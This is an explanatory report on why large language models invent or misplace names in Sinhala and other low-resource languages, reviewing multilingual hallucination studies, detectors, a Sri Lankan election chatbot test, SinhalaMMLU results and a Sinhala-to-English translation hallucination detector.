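# Invented names and facts in AI-generated Sinhala and other low-resource languages: the roles of tokenization and scarce training text

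## What is an invented entity, and why is Sinhala a hard case?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call such output hallucination. Many hallucinations involve entities, which are particular things with names, such as towns, people, organisations and books. A model may cite a book that nobody wrote, or place a real town in the wrong country. A common view is that this happens more often in languages with little digital text, such as Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka. Proposed causes include the software that cuts Sinhala writing into pieces before a model processes it and the small amount of Sinhala from which models learn.

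Irion County, Texas, has about 1,500 inhabitants, and its seat is Mertzon, a town of 747 people at the 2020 census. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the county's capital in five languages, not including Sinhala, for *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, a study of tools that detect hallucinations. The model answered "Mertzon" in English and German, but Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The paper gives its Urdu answer as Erie, Pennsylvania.

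The model got the fact wrong in three languages, but it invented nothing, since all three answers are real places. Albemarle is a county seat, but in North Carolina. Harbor Beach is in a Michigan county whose seat is Bad Axe. The Urdu spellings of "Irion" and "Erie" start with the same four letters, which may have influenced the answer "Erie", though one case cannot settle that.

### Four ways to get a name wrong

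An invented entity is a name in the output that refers to nothing that exists. "Port Irion" would have been one. Albemarle is a misplaced entity, a real name that answers some other question. A malformed name is a real name with the wrong spelling, a bad transliteration or letters from two scripts, such as "Mertzon" with a vowel missing or its second half in Latin letters. If the model had replied with a paragraph about cotton prices, that would have been text unrelated to its source, which here is the question.

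These errors probably don't all have the same cause. The Hindi answer looks like a failure to retrieve a fact that the same model produces in English. A misspelled "Mertzon" would suggest that the model retrieved the fact but failed to write it correctly. An irrelevant paragraph would suggest that the model had trouble interpreting the question. These are guesses based on the form of each error, and Datta and colleagues left the causes to future work. Still, the guesses matter for the dispute over Sinhala, because a fault in how software splits words is more likely to produce a misspelling than the name of a town in North Carolina.

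Most studies group the errors together. Datta and colleagues counted a short answer as a hallucination whenever it did not contain the reference answer, letter for letter. A person checked 50 of the capital-city answers in each language and agreed with this rule on 90% of them in English, but on only 80 to 82% in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. That is a gap of four or five answers per language, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the mistakes is more informative, because outside English most of them were correct answers spelled differently from the reference. For Fayette County, Illinois, the model gave the right town, Vandalia, in Hindi, but with a long "a" in the first syllable where the reference had it in the second, so the rule counted the answer as a hallucination. The same happened with Kingstown in Bengali. In one Urdu case, the reference answer was missing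 the "r" of Palmerston, and the rule counted the model's answer as a hallucination because it included the "r".

A few studies sort the errors by type. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark errors in English answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. An "entity" error can be fixed by changing a single item, while an "invented" error is a statement about something that does not exist, such as a book named *The Messi Diaries*. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors they found, and invented errors 14.1%. The entity category is broader than its name suggests because it includes wrong dates.

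The proportions look similar in Arabic, with a much newer model. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) put 4,000 questions to Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model built for Arabic, and had experts mark every false passage in the answers. They accepted variant transliterations of a name as correct. Of the false passages, 58.9% contradicted a known fact, 11.1% were fabrications and 1.5% were nonsensical or irrelevant. Fabrications include invented sources, events and explanations as well as invented entities, so invented names make up an unknown part of the 11.1%. Fabrications reached 28.7% in the geography questions. The mix of errors apparently depends heavily on subject matter, so a test of place names alone would probably produce a different mix from a test of science.

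*PFME* (2024), a later system for detecting and editing hallucinations, criticises Mishra and colleagues' scheme for sorting errors as subjective, especially for the invented, subjective and unverifiable types. The original figures give this criticism some support, since pairs of annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error but only 60.3% of the time on its type. Bekhouche and colleagues did better, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 (1 would be perfect) on whether an answer was hallucinated and 0.80 on the finest error types. Part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. A single good reference is enough to show that Albemarle is the wrong answer, but showing that a name refers to nothing requires a search that finds no match, which is convincing only where the records are good.

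The written instructions for annotators in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) use examples that are easy to judge. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is an entity error, and an annual conference of dragons is invented. The instructions told annotators to check each text against an English Wikipedia article. For a Sri Lankan village or a minor Sinhala poet, absence from English Wikipedia is very weak evidence of invention.

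### False, or unfaithful to a document

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

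"Hallucination" now refers to two different failures. A model can be wrong about the world, as with Albemarle, or it can be unfaithful to a document the user supplied, even if what it says is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the usual labels for these, "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination. The broad definition of hallucination covers both, as fluent output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. *HAD* (2025), a set of models for detecting hallucinations, uses about the same definition.

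The two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose specifying for every test which "world" counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. Claims whose truth the rules leave unknown do not count as false.

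*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with either the text the model was given (an "intrinsic" hallucination) or the text it was trained on ("extrinsic"). It treats the truth of the output separately, as factuality. If a model repeats a false statement from its training text, that is a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers because refusing to answer when uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge. However, the definition makes hallucination hard to verify from outside, since few people can inspect a commercial model's training text. Datta and colleagues' Hindi and Bengali answers probably count as hallucinations under either the broader or the narrower definition, because they are false and the English answer suggests that the right one was somewhere in the training text.

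Bang and colleagues also asked 13 models about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and counted how often the answer did not state that the model had no such information. This failure rate ranged from 6.88% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.36% for a small Mistral model. It was 40.82% for Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the Irion County example. In this test, the person asking supplies the false name and the model answers as if it were real, which is not quite the same as a model producing a false name unprompted.

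### Tokens, tokenizers and pre-training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a character or even part of a character. It writes one token at a time. Given the question and the text written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one (in the Irion County example, always the most probable), adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. No step checks whether the finished name exists or fits the question. After the Bengali for "Harbor", "Beach" is a very plausible next word, even though the question was about a dry county in west Texas.

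The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. It replaces each token with a number, because the model computes only with numbers, and turns the numbers the model outputs back into text. Developers set the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model. A common English word is usually a single token, while the tokenizer splits a rare name into several. It also splits many ordinary words in scripts that its vocabulary covers poorly, such as Sinhala.

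Pre-training is the long first stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of raw text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one, so if a model can produce "Mertzon", it is mostly because the text included sentences about Mertzon. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

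The tokenizer is separate from the training text but not independent of it. Developers usually derive the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, so a language that is rare in the sample tends to get few tokens of its own. Finding out which of the two causes wrong names therefore requires separating their effects.

### Sinhala, and what "low-resource" covers

About 17 million people speak Sinhala as their first language, according to *Survey on Publicly Available Sinhala Natural Language Processing Tools and Research* (de Silva, 2019, last revised September 2026). Including second-language speakers, 85.2% of Sri Lankans can read and write it. Sri Lanka is the only country where Sinhala is an official language, and most Sinhala text comes from there. Sinhala is an Indo-Aryan language related to Hindi and Bengali, but it has its own script, which shares no letters with theirs.

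Written and spoken Sinhala differ in their core grammar. In written Sinhala, the verb must agree with its subject in gender, number and person, and the word order is strictly subject, object, verb. In speech, the word order is loose, and one verb form, the masculine third person singular, can be used with every noun. A user who types a question the way people talk is therefore using different grammar from the newspaper or encyclopedia article that contains the answer. It is an open question whether this makes models worse at names.

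Many people also type Sinhala in Latin letters, which is known locally as "Singlish". De Silva describes a collection of 63,471 YouTube comments on Sinhala music videos, of which 28,043, or 44%, were originally typed this way. Such comments are very informal, and the share in other kinds of text is surely lower. But these comments give a model Sri Lankan names in two scripts, with no single accepted spelling in Latin letters.

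Spelling causes problems even within the Sinhala script. The language has two letters for "n" and two for "l" that once stood for different sounds but no longer do in ordinary speech, so a misspelled name can still sound right. Nouns also take endings where English uses separate words, so "to the tree" is one word in Sinhala, as is "to Colombo". A test that looks for an exact string of letters, like the one that rejected Vandalia in Hindi, could easily count a correct Sinhala answer as a hallucination.

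There are references for checking names. De Silva lists a gazetteer of Sri Lankan place names in several languages and a government-run Sinhala encyclopedia, with some articles fuller than those in Sinhala Wikipedia. The encyclopedia seems to have had few recent updates.

De Silva calls Sinhala "resource-poor". The more common term, low-resource language, means one with little digital text, labelled data (examples that people have marked up for training or testing) or software compared with English. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. *UrduFactCheck*, by Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, applies the label to Urdu, which has more than 200 million speakers. Tamil, Sri Lanka's other official language, is also called low-resource, although it has more speakers worldwide than Sinhala and, as a result, more datasets and tools. In the Irion County example the label even covers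 Hindi, whose share of one large web corpus is roughly 27 times that of Sinhala. Results from Hindi or Urdu are some evidence about Sinhala, but both languages use different scripts from Sinhala, and Hindi has far more text.

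## Do models hallucinate more in low-resource languages?

Models probably do hallucinate more in low-resource languages, at least open models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, but the broadest of them found no such pattern. None of the three measured a hallucination rate in Sinhala or gave a separate rate for invented names.

A hallucination rate is the share of a model's output that a study judges to be hallucinated. The studies count that share in different units. If the only error in a 100-token answer is a three-token name, the rate is 3% when a study counts tokens but 100% when it counts answers.

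### The same people in 19 languages

In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) asked six open models for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each person had a Wikipedia article in all 19 languages, so the researchers could ask about the same people in each language.

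In the paper's recommended version of the test, GPT-4 translated each biography into English. A small Mistral model then split the translation into short statements, such as a birth date or an award, and checked each one against the summary of the person's English Wikipedia article. The score is the share of statements that the summary supports, with a penalty for biographies of fewer than ten statements. On English biographies that people had already checked, the Mistral model had an error rate of 9 to 11%.

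The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The last column below is the product of the averages in the two columns before it, so it is only approximate.

| Language group | Examples | Statements supported | Statements per biography | Unsupported statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high-resource | English | 71.8% | 82 | about 23 |
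| High-resource | Spanish, Japanese | 69.3% | 73 | about 22 |
| Medium-resource | Hindi, Thai | 61.3% | 59 | about 23 |
| Low-resource | Tamil, Swahili | 47.6% | 34 | about 18 |

The share of unsupported statements rises from 28% in English to 52% in the low-resource group. But biographies in the low-resource languages are less than half as long, so on average they contain slightly fewer unsupported statements than English ones. Whether models hallucinate more in these languages therefore depends on whether hallucinations are counted per statement or per biography. The rate per statement is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular name.

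An unsupported statement can still be true. A model that repeats a true detail from a Tamil article can lose points because the English summary leaves it out. When Chataigner and colleagues checked the Wikipedia summaries against the English ones, those in other languages scored much lower than the English summaries did. But the gap remained when they checked biographies against Wikipedia in the same language. The low-resource score fell to 44.4%, while English stayed at about 70%. This check also has a weakness, because the Mistral model had to work in all 19 languages.

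When the researchers made the request in English but still asked for the biography in a low-resource language, the score for those languages rose from 47.6% to 56.9%. The models apparently had some knowledge that they did not use when asked in Tamil or Swahili.

The low-resource group consists of Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese. The models rarely answered in Malay or Javanese when asked to, and the researchers discarded answers in the wrong language, so those two languages contributed few biographies. Most of the 485 people were American, and all were famous enough to have articles in 19 languages. Writing accurately about a Sri Lankan provincial politician would probably be much harder.

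### Thirty languages and no trend

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* covers more languages and reaches a different result. The study tested 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions answerable from 25,685 Wikipedia articles in those languages, and the models answered from memory. A detector, built by modifying an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

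Detectors make mistakes, and they make more of them in some languages than in others. ul Islam and colleagues corrected for this using two measures of the detector's quality. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. The estimated rate is:

rate = (precision × detected tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

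Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens in some language and the detector flags 900 of them. If the detector's precision is 80%, 720 of the flagged tokens are real hallucinations. If its recall is 60%, those 720 are 60% of the true total, which must be 1,200, or 12% of all tokens. If its recall were 90%, the true total would be 800, or 8%. Lowering the recall estimate from 90% to 60% therefore raises the language's estimated hallucination rate by half, even though the model's answers stay the same.

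To measure precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in each language and plant errors in them. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors by hand. For three models in those five languages, hallucination rates based on GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on human labels (the maximum is 1). The researchers used this to justify relying on GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages.

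Across all 30 languages, the hallucination rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Averaged across languages, the models hallucinated 7 to 12% of their tokens. The two Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.83%, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.81%. This is the opposite of what people commonly expect, since Sindhi, an Indo-Aryan language like Sinhala, has a Wikipedia of only about 18,000 articles.

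The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. This matches the biography study, where the number of unsupported statements was no higher in low-resource languages, but the two studies' findings on the hallucination rate conflict.

ul Islam and colleagues also found that models whose developers list more supported languages hallucinate more (r = 0.88, p = 0.049). EuroLLM, for instance, supports 35 languages, while Gemma 2 officially supports only English. The result would matter for Sinhala if it meant that adding languages to a model makes it less accurate. However, a correlation of 0.88 with that p-value implies only five data points, and the model families differ in much besides their language lists. Gemma's low rate could come from better training data. The lists are also a loose guide to ability, given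 that Gemma did best in a test of 30 languages. Models' own accounts are no better. According to *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), models' answers about which languages they support change with the wording of the question and are consistently too optimistic.

### Icelandic

A newer study, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026), again supports the common view. It tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, with 1,000 questions per language. Each question came with text from a Wikipedia article that contained the answer word for word, so the benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, measures faithfulness to a supplied document rather than prior knowledge of the subject.

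The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave answers with at least one hallucinated token to 7% of the questions in English, 17% in German, 52% in Danish and 60% in Icelandic. For the largest, the 70-billion-parameter Cogito, the figures were 3%, 6%, 8% and 19%. The largest model gave far fewer faulty answers in every language, but still had about six times as many in Icelandic as in English. Hallucination rates per token followed the same order.

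Thoresen and Smart created example hallucinations for 215 languages but trained detectors only for 30 European ones. Four European languages are a narrow basis for conclusions about Sinhala, especially because all four use the Latin alphabet.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The Icelandic and 30-language results do not necessarily conflict, because the two tests measure different errors. In the Icelandic test, an error means the model misread or miscopied a passage, while in the 30-language test it means the model gave a wrong fact from memory. A model could read Icelandic poorly and still recall facts in it no worse than usual. The biographies also tested memory, so this difference does not explain why their results conflict with the 30-language result.

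The choice between counting tokens and counting answers doesn't explain the conflict either. Thoresen and Smart found the gap with both counts. If ul Islam and colleagues had counted faulty answers, they would probably have found more of them in high-resource languages, where answers were longer and so had more chances to include an error. That would have moved their result further from the Icelandic one. The effect of length also shows up within a single language. In Arabic, *HalluScore* (2026) found that Claude Opus, which wrote about 25 words per answer, tended to give partly false answers more often than GPT-5, which wrote about 8.

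Short answers don't seem to hide a higher hallucination rate in low-resource languages, either. A model that writes less could have a lower rate because it includes only its safest facts. But the low-resource biographies were both the shortest and the least accurate, and in the 30-language study, answer length in a language had almost no correlation with its hallucination rate (r = -0.05). The penalty for very short biographies lowers some of the low-resource scores, but the average low-resource biography had 34 statements, well above the threshold of ten.

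A more likely explanation is the choice of questions. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, whereas ul Islam and colleagues took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia. They accepted only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a substantial history of edits by several people, and they excluded articles tagged as unfinished or lacking references. These rules sensibly exclude poor references, but they leave few articles in a small Wikipedia. Only 519 Sindhi articles and 186 Hindi ones entered the final set, compared with nearly 1,000 in most of the larger languages. The remaining articles may well cover prominent subjects that models have also learned about from English text. If so, the Sindhi questions were easier than the Hebrew ones, and comparing the two rates reveals little about the languages themselves.

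The detector is another weak point. It was trained on about 30,000 English examples machine-translated into the 30 languages, and it performed unevenly across them. In tests on errors that GPT-4 planted, it found 69% of the hallucinated tokens in Sindhi but only 33% in Hebrew. The correction formula therefore multiplied the share of flagged tokens by about 2.5 in Hebrew and 1.2 in Sindhi. Without the correction, the rates would be about 6.7% in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, so most of the gap between the highest and lowest language comes from the correction. That correction might be right if the detector really misses two-thirds of Hebrew hallucinations. But if the detector is better at finding errors that models make on their own than those GPT-4 planted, the published Hebrew rate is too high.

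The human labels give some idea of how uncertain these corrections are. In German, the formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by 1.04 using GPT-4's labels and by 0.79 using the human ones, so the human labels give a rate about a quarter lower. Both sets of labels come from test passages that GPT-4 had filled with errors, and ordinary answers contain fewer. When errors are rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms, so precision is probably lower in ordinary answers than in the tests, and the true rates are probably lower than the published ones. Because these mistakes differ between languages, they could hide a real link between hallucination and scarce text.

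Detectors can also create a gap where there is none. Thoresen and Smart applied no correction, and warn that their detector may raise false alarms more often in lower-resource languages. They report its accuracy only for Danish and German, where it classified about 90% of tokens correctly. They also note that words in low-resource languages are split into more tokens, which gives the detector more to flag. Performance also varied by language for *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of a reference text. It scored about 98% in English and 96% in French on one test, but was weaker in Bengali and weakest in Amharic.

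Vague answers can make a model look more accurate than it is. "She was an important writer with many readers" contains no name or date that could be wrong. ul Islam and colleagues measured whether answers were correct but not how much of the relevant information they contained. They read 60 answers from one model in German and Arabic, and found that 5% were "I don't know" and another 10% repeated words or sentences. They report no such check for Sindhi. If the Sindhi answers contained less information than the German ones, that alone could explain a low hallucination rate in Sindhi.

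How often models abstain, meaning they answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, varies by language, but not in a consistent direction. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable maths problems. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models recognised more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and wrongly rejected fewer of the solvable ones. With a prompt that made every model abstain more, the Qwen3 models and a Gemma model wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and more still in Greek.

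The 30-language study left out many of the languages in which hallucination should be worst. The researchers had planned to include more languages, but they dropped Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to create test data. Most of the remaining languages are European. If hallucination rises steeply only when a language has very little text, this sample would largely miss the increase. Sinhala is also absent, and its closest relatives in the sample are Hindi, Urdu and Sindhi.

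Of the three studies, the one using biographies gives the best evidence on whether the same question gets a less accurate answer in a low-resource language, because only that study held the subjects constant and tested memory. Like the 30-language study, it is weakened by its reliance on GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote Tamil too poorly for ul Islam and colleagues, yet Chataigner and colleagues used it to translate the Tamil biographies into English. Translating out of a language is usually easier than writing in it, but the translation surely made some true statements false. These errors probably explain part of the 24-point gap between English and the low-resource group, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

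### Newer and larger models

All three studies used open models from 2025 or earlier, none with more than 72 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and little has been published about how their hallucination rates vary by language.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, includes a test of factual hallucination but does not divide the results by language. Its multilingual results come from tests of general knowledge. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on one that covers 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and 93.0% on another that covers English and ten Indian languages, including Tamil. These high scores suggest that the gap has narrowed greatly since 2024. But the questions are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether a model invents names. An average can also hide poor performance in one language.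 If Fable 5.1 had scored 95% in 41 of the 42 languages and 53% in the other, its average would still be 94%.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was tested for hallucination in 12 languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card from April 2026, gives their combined results. The questions were difficult by design and came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. It was therefore wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it tried to answer. A model that abstained more in one language than in another could give fewer wrong answers there without knowing any more.

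*HalluScore* tested GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and Claude models on questions chosen to provoke hallucinations. Claude Sonnet made factual errors in 36% of its answers, and o3 in more than 80%. All the questions were in Arabic, so the results cannot show whether the models would have done better in English.

Translation tests provide indirect evidence that recent models still do worse in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back again, and scored how much of the original meaning survived. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 with high-resource languages, 91.6 with medium-resource ones and 79.4 with low-resource ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 with high-resource languages to 27.8 with low-resource ones. These scores measure lost meaning rather than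 invented names, but a model that garbles a text in translation is likely to have trouble with the names in it too.

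## What has been measured in Sinhala itself?

A brief search of recent papers found no study that counts how often language models invent names when writing in Sinhala, though one may exist. The closest evidence is a test in which chatbots answered questions about a Sri Lankan election. Researchers have also given models Sinhala exam questions, but these are multiple choice, so the model can't invent a name. Studies of translation from Sinhala don't test names written in Sinhala, because the model writes them in English.

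### The 2025 local elections

In April 2025, shortly before Sri Lanka's first local elections in almost seven years, Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek with 18 questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Sixteen questions were about the electoral process, such as how to register and who the main candidates were. The other two were about which party to vote for.

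The chatbots did best in Sinhala, with 71.9% of the answers about the process correct, against 68.8% in English and 64.1% in Tamil. (The executive summary has 71.8% for Sinhala and 68.1% for English, but 68.1% matches no whole number of answers and is probably a slip.) Each percentage rests on only 64 answers, 16 from each chatbot, which gives these counts:

| Language | Correct | Partially correct | False or misleading | No information |
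|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 46 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| English | 44 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tamil | 41 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Sinhala leads English by two answers. If the chatbots were equally accurate in both languages, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 70% of the time. The same calculation for the five-answer gap between Sinhala and Tamil gives about a third. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, but they aren't fully independent because all four chatbots answered the same questions.

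With so few answers, small details also affect the scores a lot. ChatGPT declined to answer twice, both times in English. Without those refusals, the English score is 44 out of 62, or 71.0%, almost the same as in Sinhala. In Tamil, all four chatbots told users they could register to vote at regional offices, which was not possible for this election. That one question could account for most of the gap between Tamil and Sinhala.

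So the test is some evidence against a very large disadvantage for Sinhala, such as the 24-point gap between English and low-resource languages that Chataigner and colleagues found in biographies. It could easily have missed a disadvantage of ten points, and it does not show that chatbots are more accurate in Sinhala than in English.

It is also unclear how much of the chatbots' answers came from their training. Democracy Reporting International does not say whether web search was on, but some answers linked to news articles or cited Wikipedia, so at least some of the chatbots probably searched. A chatbot that searches can use an English page to answer in Sinhala, which tests reading and translation more than knowledge from training and would tend to shrink the differences between languages.

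All four chatbots did badly on the question about the main candidates. ChatGPT gave the number of presidential candidates and results from past elections. DeepSeek listed presidential and parliamentary candidates as if they were standing in the 2025 local elections. Gemini and Copilot also gave wrong lists, often from Wikipedia or earlier elections. These errors are mostly misplaced entities, meaning real candidates from a different election. The likely cause is that the Election Commission's website had no up-to-date list of candidates at the time, which has little to do with Sinhala.

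Copilot may have invented a political party in one Sinhala answer. Asked which party to support for workers' rights, it suggested the "Sri Lanka Workers' People's Front", which it said was contesting the elections independently. The researchers graded this answer for political bias, not for whether the party exists. The name resembles that of the Sri Lanka People's Front, one of the main parties, so Copilot may have garbled a real name. The party could also be real but obscure, since independent groups can stand in local elections and may leave few traces online. The published English name is presumably a translation of Copilot's Sinhala, which makes the party even harder to trace.

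### Exam questions

*SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 7,044 multiple-choice questions for school grades 6 to 13, collected from Sri Lankan exams and learning websites. The questions were originally written in Sinhala, so translation errors are not a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two best models and the best open model.

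| Questions | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 1,084 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 45.9 |
| Business studies | 477 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Humanities | 3,419 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 39.8 |
| Other | 1,038 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 38.9 |
| Sinhala language and literature | 397 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 38.9 |
| Science | 629 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 45.6 |
| All | 7,044 | 67.7 | 63.0 | 41.2 |
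| Cultural subset | 1,608 | 39.4 | 39.1 | 30.0 |

Pramodya and colleagues conclude that models struggle with humanities questions because the questions depend on local culture. The scores by domain support this only weakly, since Claude did worse in science than in the humanities. Much better evidence comes from a subset of 1,608 questions that the researchers selected because they require knowledge of Sinhala vocabulary, literature or culture. Most are from subjects such as drama, traditional dance, music and Sri Lankan history. Claude scored 28 points lower on this subset than it did overall. Within the subset, it did well on Buddhism and the Sinhala language and badly on traditional music, drama and history. GPT-4o was comparatively better at music and history.

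However, the test can't separate difficulty with Sinhala from difficulty with the subject. The researchers did not ask the same questions in English, and a model that can't name the founder of a Sri Lankan dynasty in Sinhala may not be able to in any language. They also did not give the questions to students, so the cultural questions may simply be harder. Claude also did worse on questions containing a negative phrase, such as "which of these is false", getting 58% right compared with 68% on the others.

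Most of the open models scored close to the 23% or so expected from random guessing, since most questions have four options and the hardest usually have five. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that placed Irion County's seat in North Carolina when asked in Hindi, scored 24.6%. Seven smaller models all scored 21.65% on the language questions, which suggests that they chose the same option number nearly every time. The researchers ran the open models in a compressed form to save memory, which may have lowered some scores.

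The multiple-choice format limits what these results can show about names. One question asks who wrote the poetry book *Prabuddha* and lists four Sri Lankan writers. A model can choose the wrong writer, which is a misplaced entity, but it can't invent or misspell a name because it answers with a number.

Some of Claude's wrong answers to the five-option questions probably came from partial knowledge rather than complete ignorance. When the researchers removed one wrong option at random from each question, Claude's score rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The option Claude had wrongly chosen would have disappeared in about 10% of all these questions. If its other answers stayed the same, Claude found the right answer in about six out of ten such cases, while guessing among the four remaining options would have found it in one out of four.

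### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published SinhalaMMLU scores for the models of 2026. The most recent Sinhala scores for leading models come from Global MMLU, a version of the widely used English general-knowledge test MMLU translated into many languages. Anthropic published them in February 2026 in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.1% in Sinhala, 4.8 points below its English score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 90.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 92.2%. Sonnet 4.6's Sinhala score was close to its average across all the languages tested (88.7%), while its score in its worst language was 16.2 points below English. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a higher average on the same test but no separate Sinhala score.

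These results suggest that the best models now understand written Sinhala well and can use much of their general knowledge in it. They provide little evidence about Sri Lankan names, because the questions were translated from English. The translations also sound unnatural in places. Pramodya and colleagues asked two Sinhala speakers to rate how natural 100 science questions from each test sounded. On a 100-point scale, the original Sinhala questions scored 97.3 and the translated ones 71.1. One translated question spelled out the English word "plasmolysis" in Sinhala letters instead of using the Sinhala scientific term. Such a question may be easier for a model that has learned the English word than for a Sri Lankan student.

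Tests with more local content give lower or more mixed results. *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 64.5% of questions about everyday physical situations. However, its limitations section lists the model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, and the researchers ran the test only once. *LKValues* (2026), a test of judgements about Sri Lankan social values, found that many models, including Llama-3.3-70B and the much larger Qwen3-235B, did substantially better in English than in Sinhala. Several others had small gaps, and Kimi-K2 did slightly better in Sinhala. Neither test measures whether models get names right.

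### Translation

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built a detector for hallucinations in Sinhala-to-English translations. A hallucination here is a fluent translation that does not match the Sinhala sentence, so the study concerns faithfulness to the source rather than factual accuracy.

The researchers had no collection of real errors to learn from, so they created artificial ones. They took 7,500 Sinhala sentences with English translations and planned five corrupted versions of each translation. Together with the originals, this made 45,000 examples, although about 4,900 of the planned corruptions failed and remained correct translations. Their program corrupted the English in five ways, often combining two of them:

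- It swapped a named entity for another of the same type.
- It replaced a word with its opposite.
- It exchanged the subject and object of a verb.
- It changed a number.
- It had a translation model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness, and kept the result only if it differed enough from the original.

The first method replaces names with ones from other sentences in the collection. It can swap one town for another, which creates a misplaced entity, but it does not make up a town. The random rewriting might occasionally produce an invented name, but the labels do not separate such cases from other errors.

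The detector's AUROC was 0.970, meaning that a randomly chosen corrupted translation had a 97% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Because the program had edited only the English text, the detector might have learned to recognise odd English. But its score fell to 0.540 when the researchers paired the translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, and to 0.507 when they removed the Sinhala, so it does compare the two languages. A separate detector trained on the English alone still reached 0.850, which shows that many of the artificial errors are visible without the Sinhala, and real hallucinations may be harder to spot.

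Swapped names were among the easier errors for the detector to find. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 for swapped names and 0.804 for cases where the program had exchanged subject and object.

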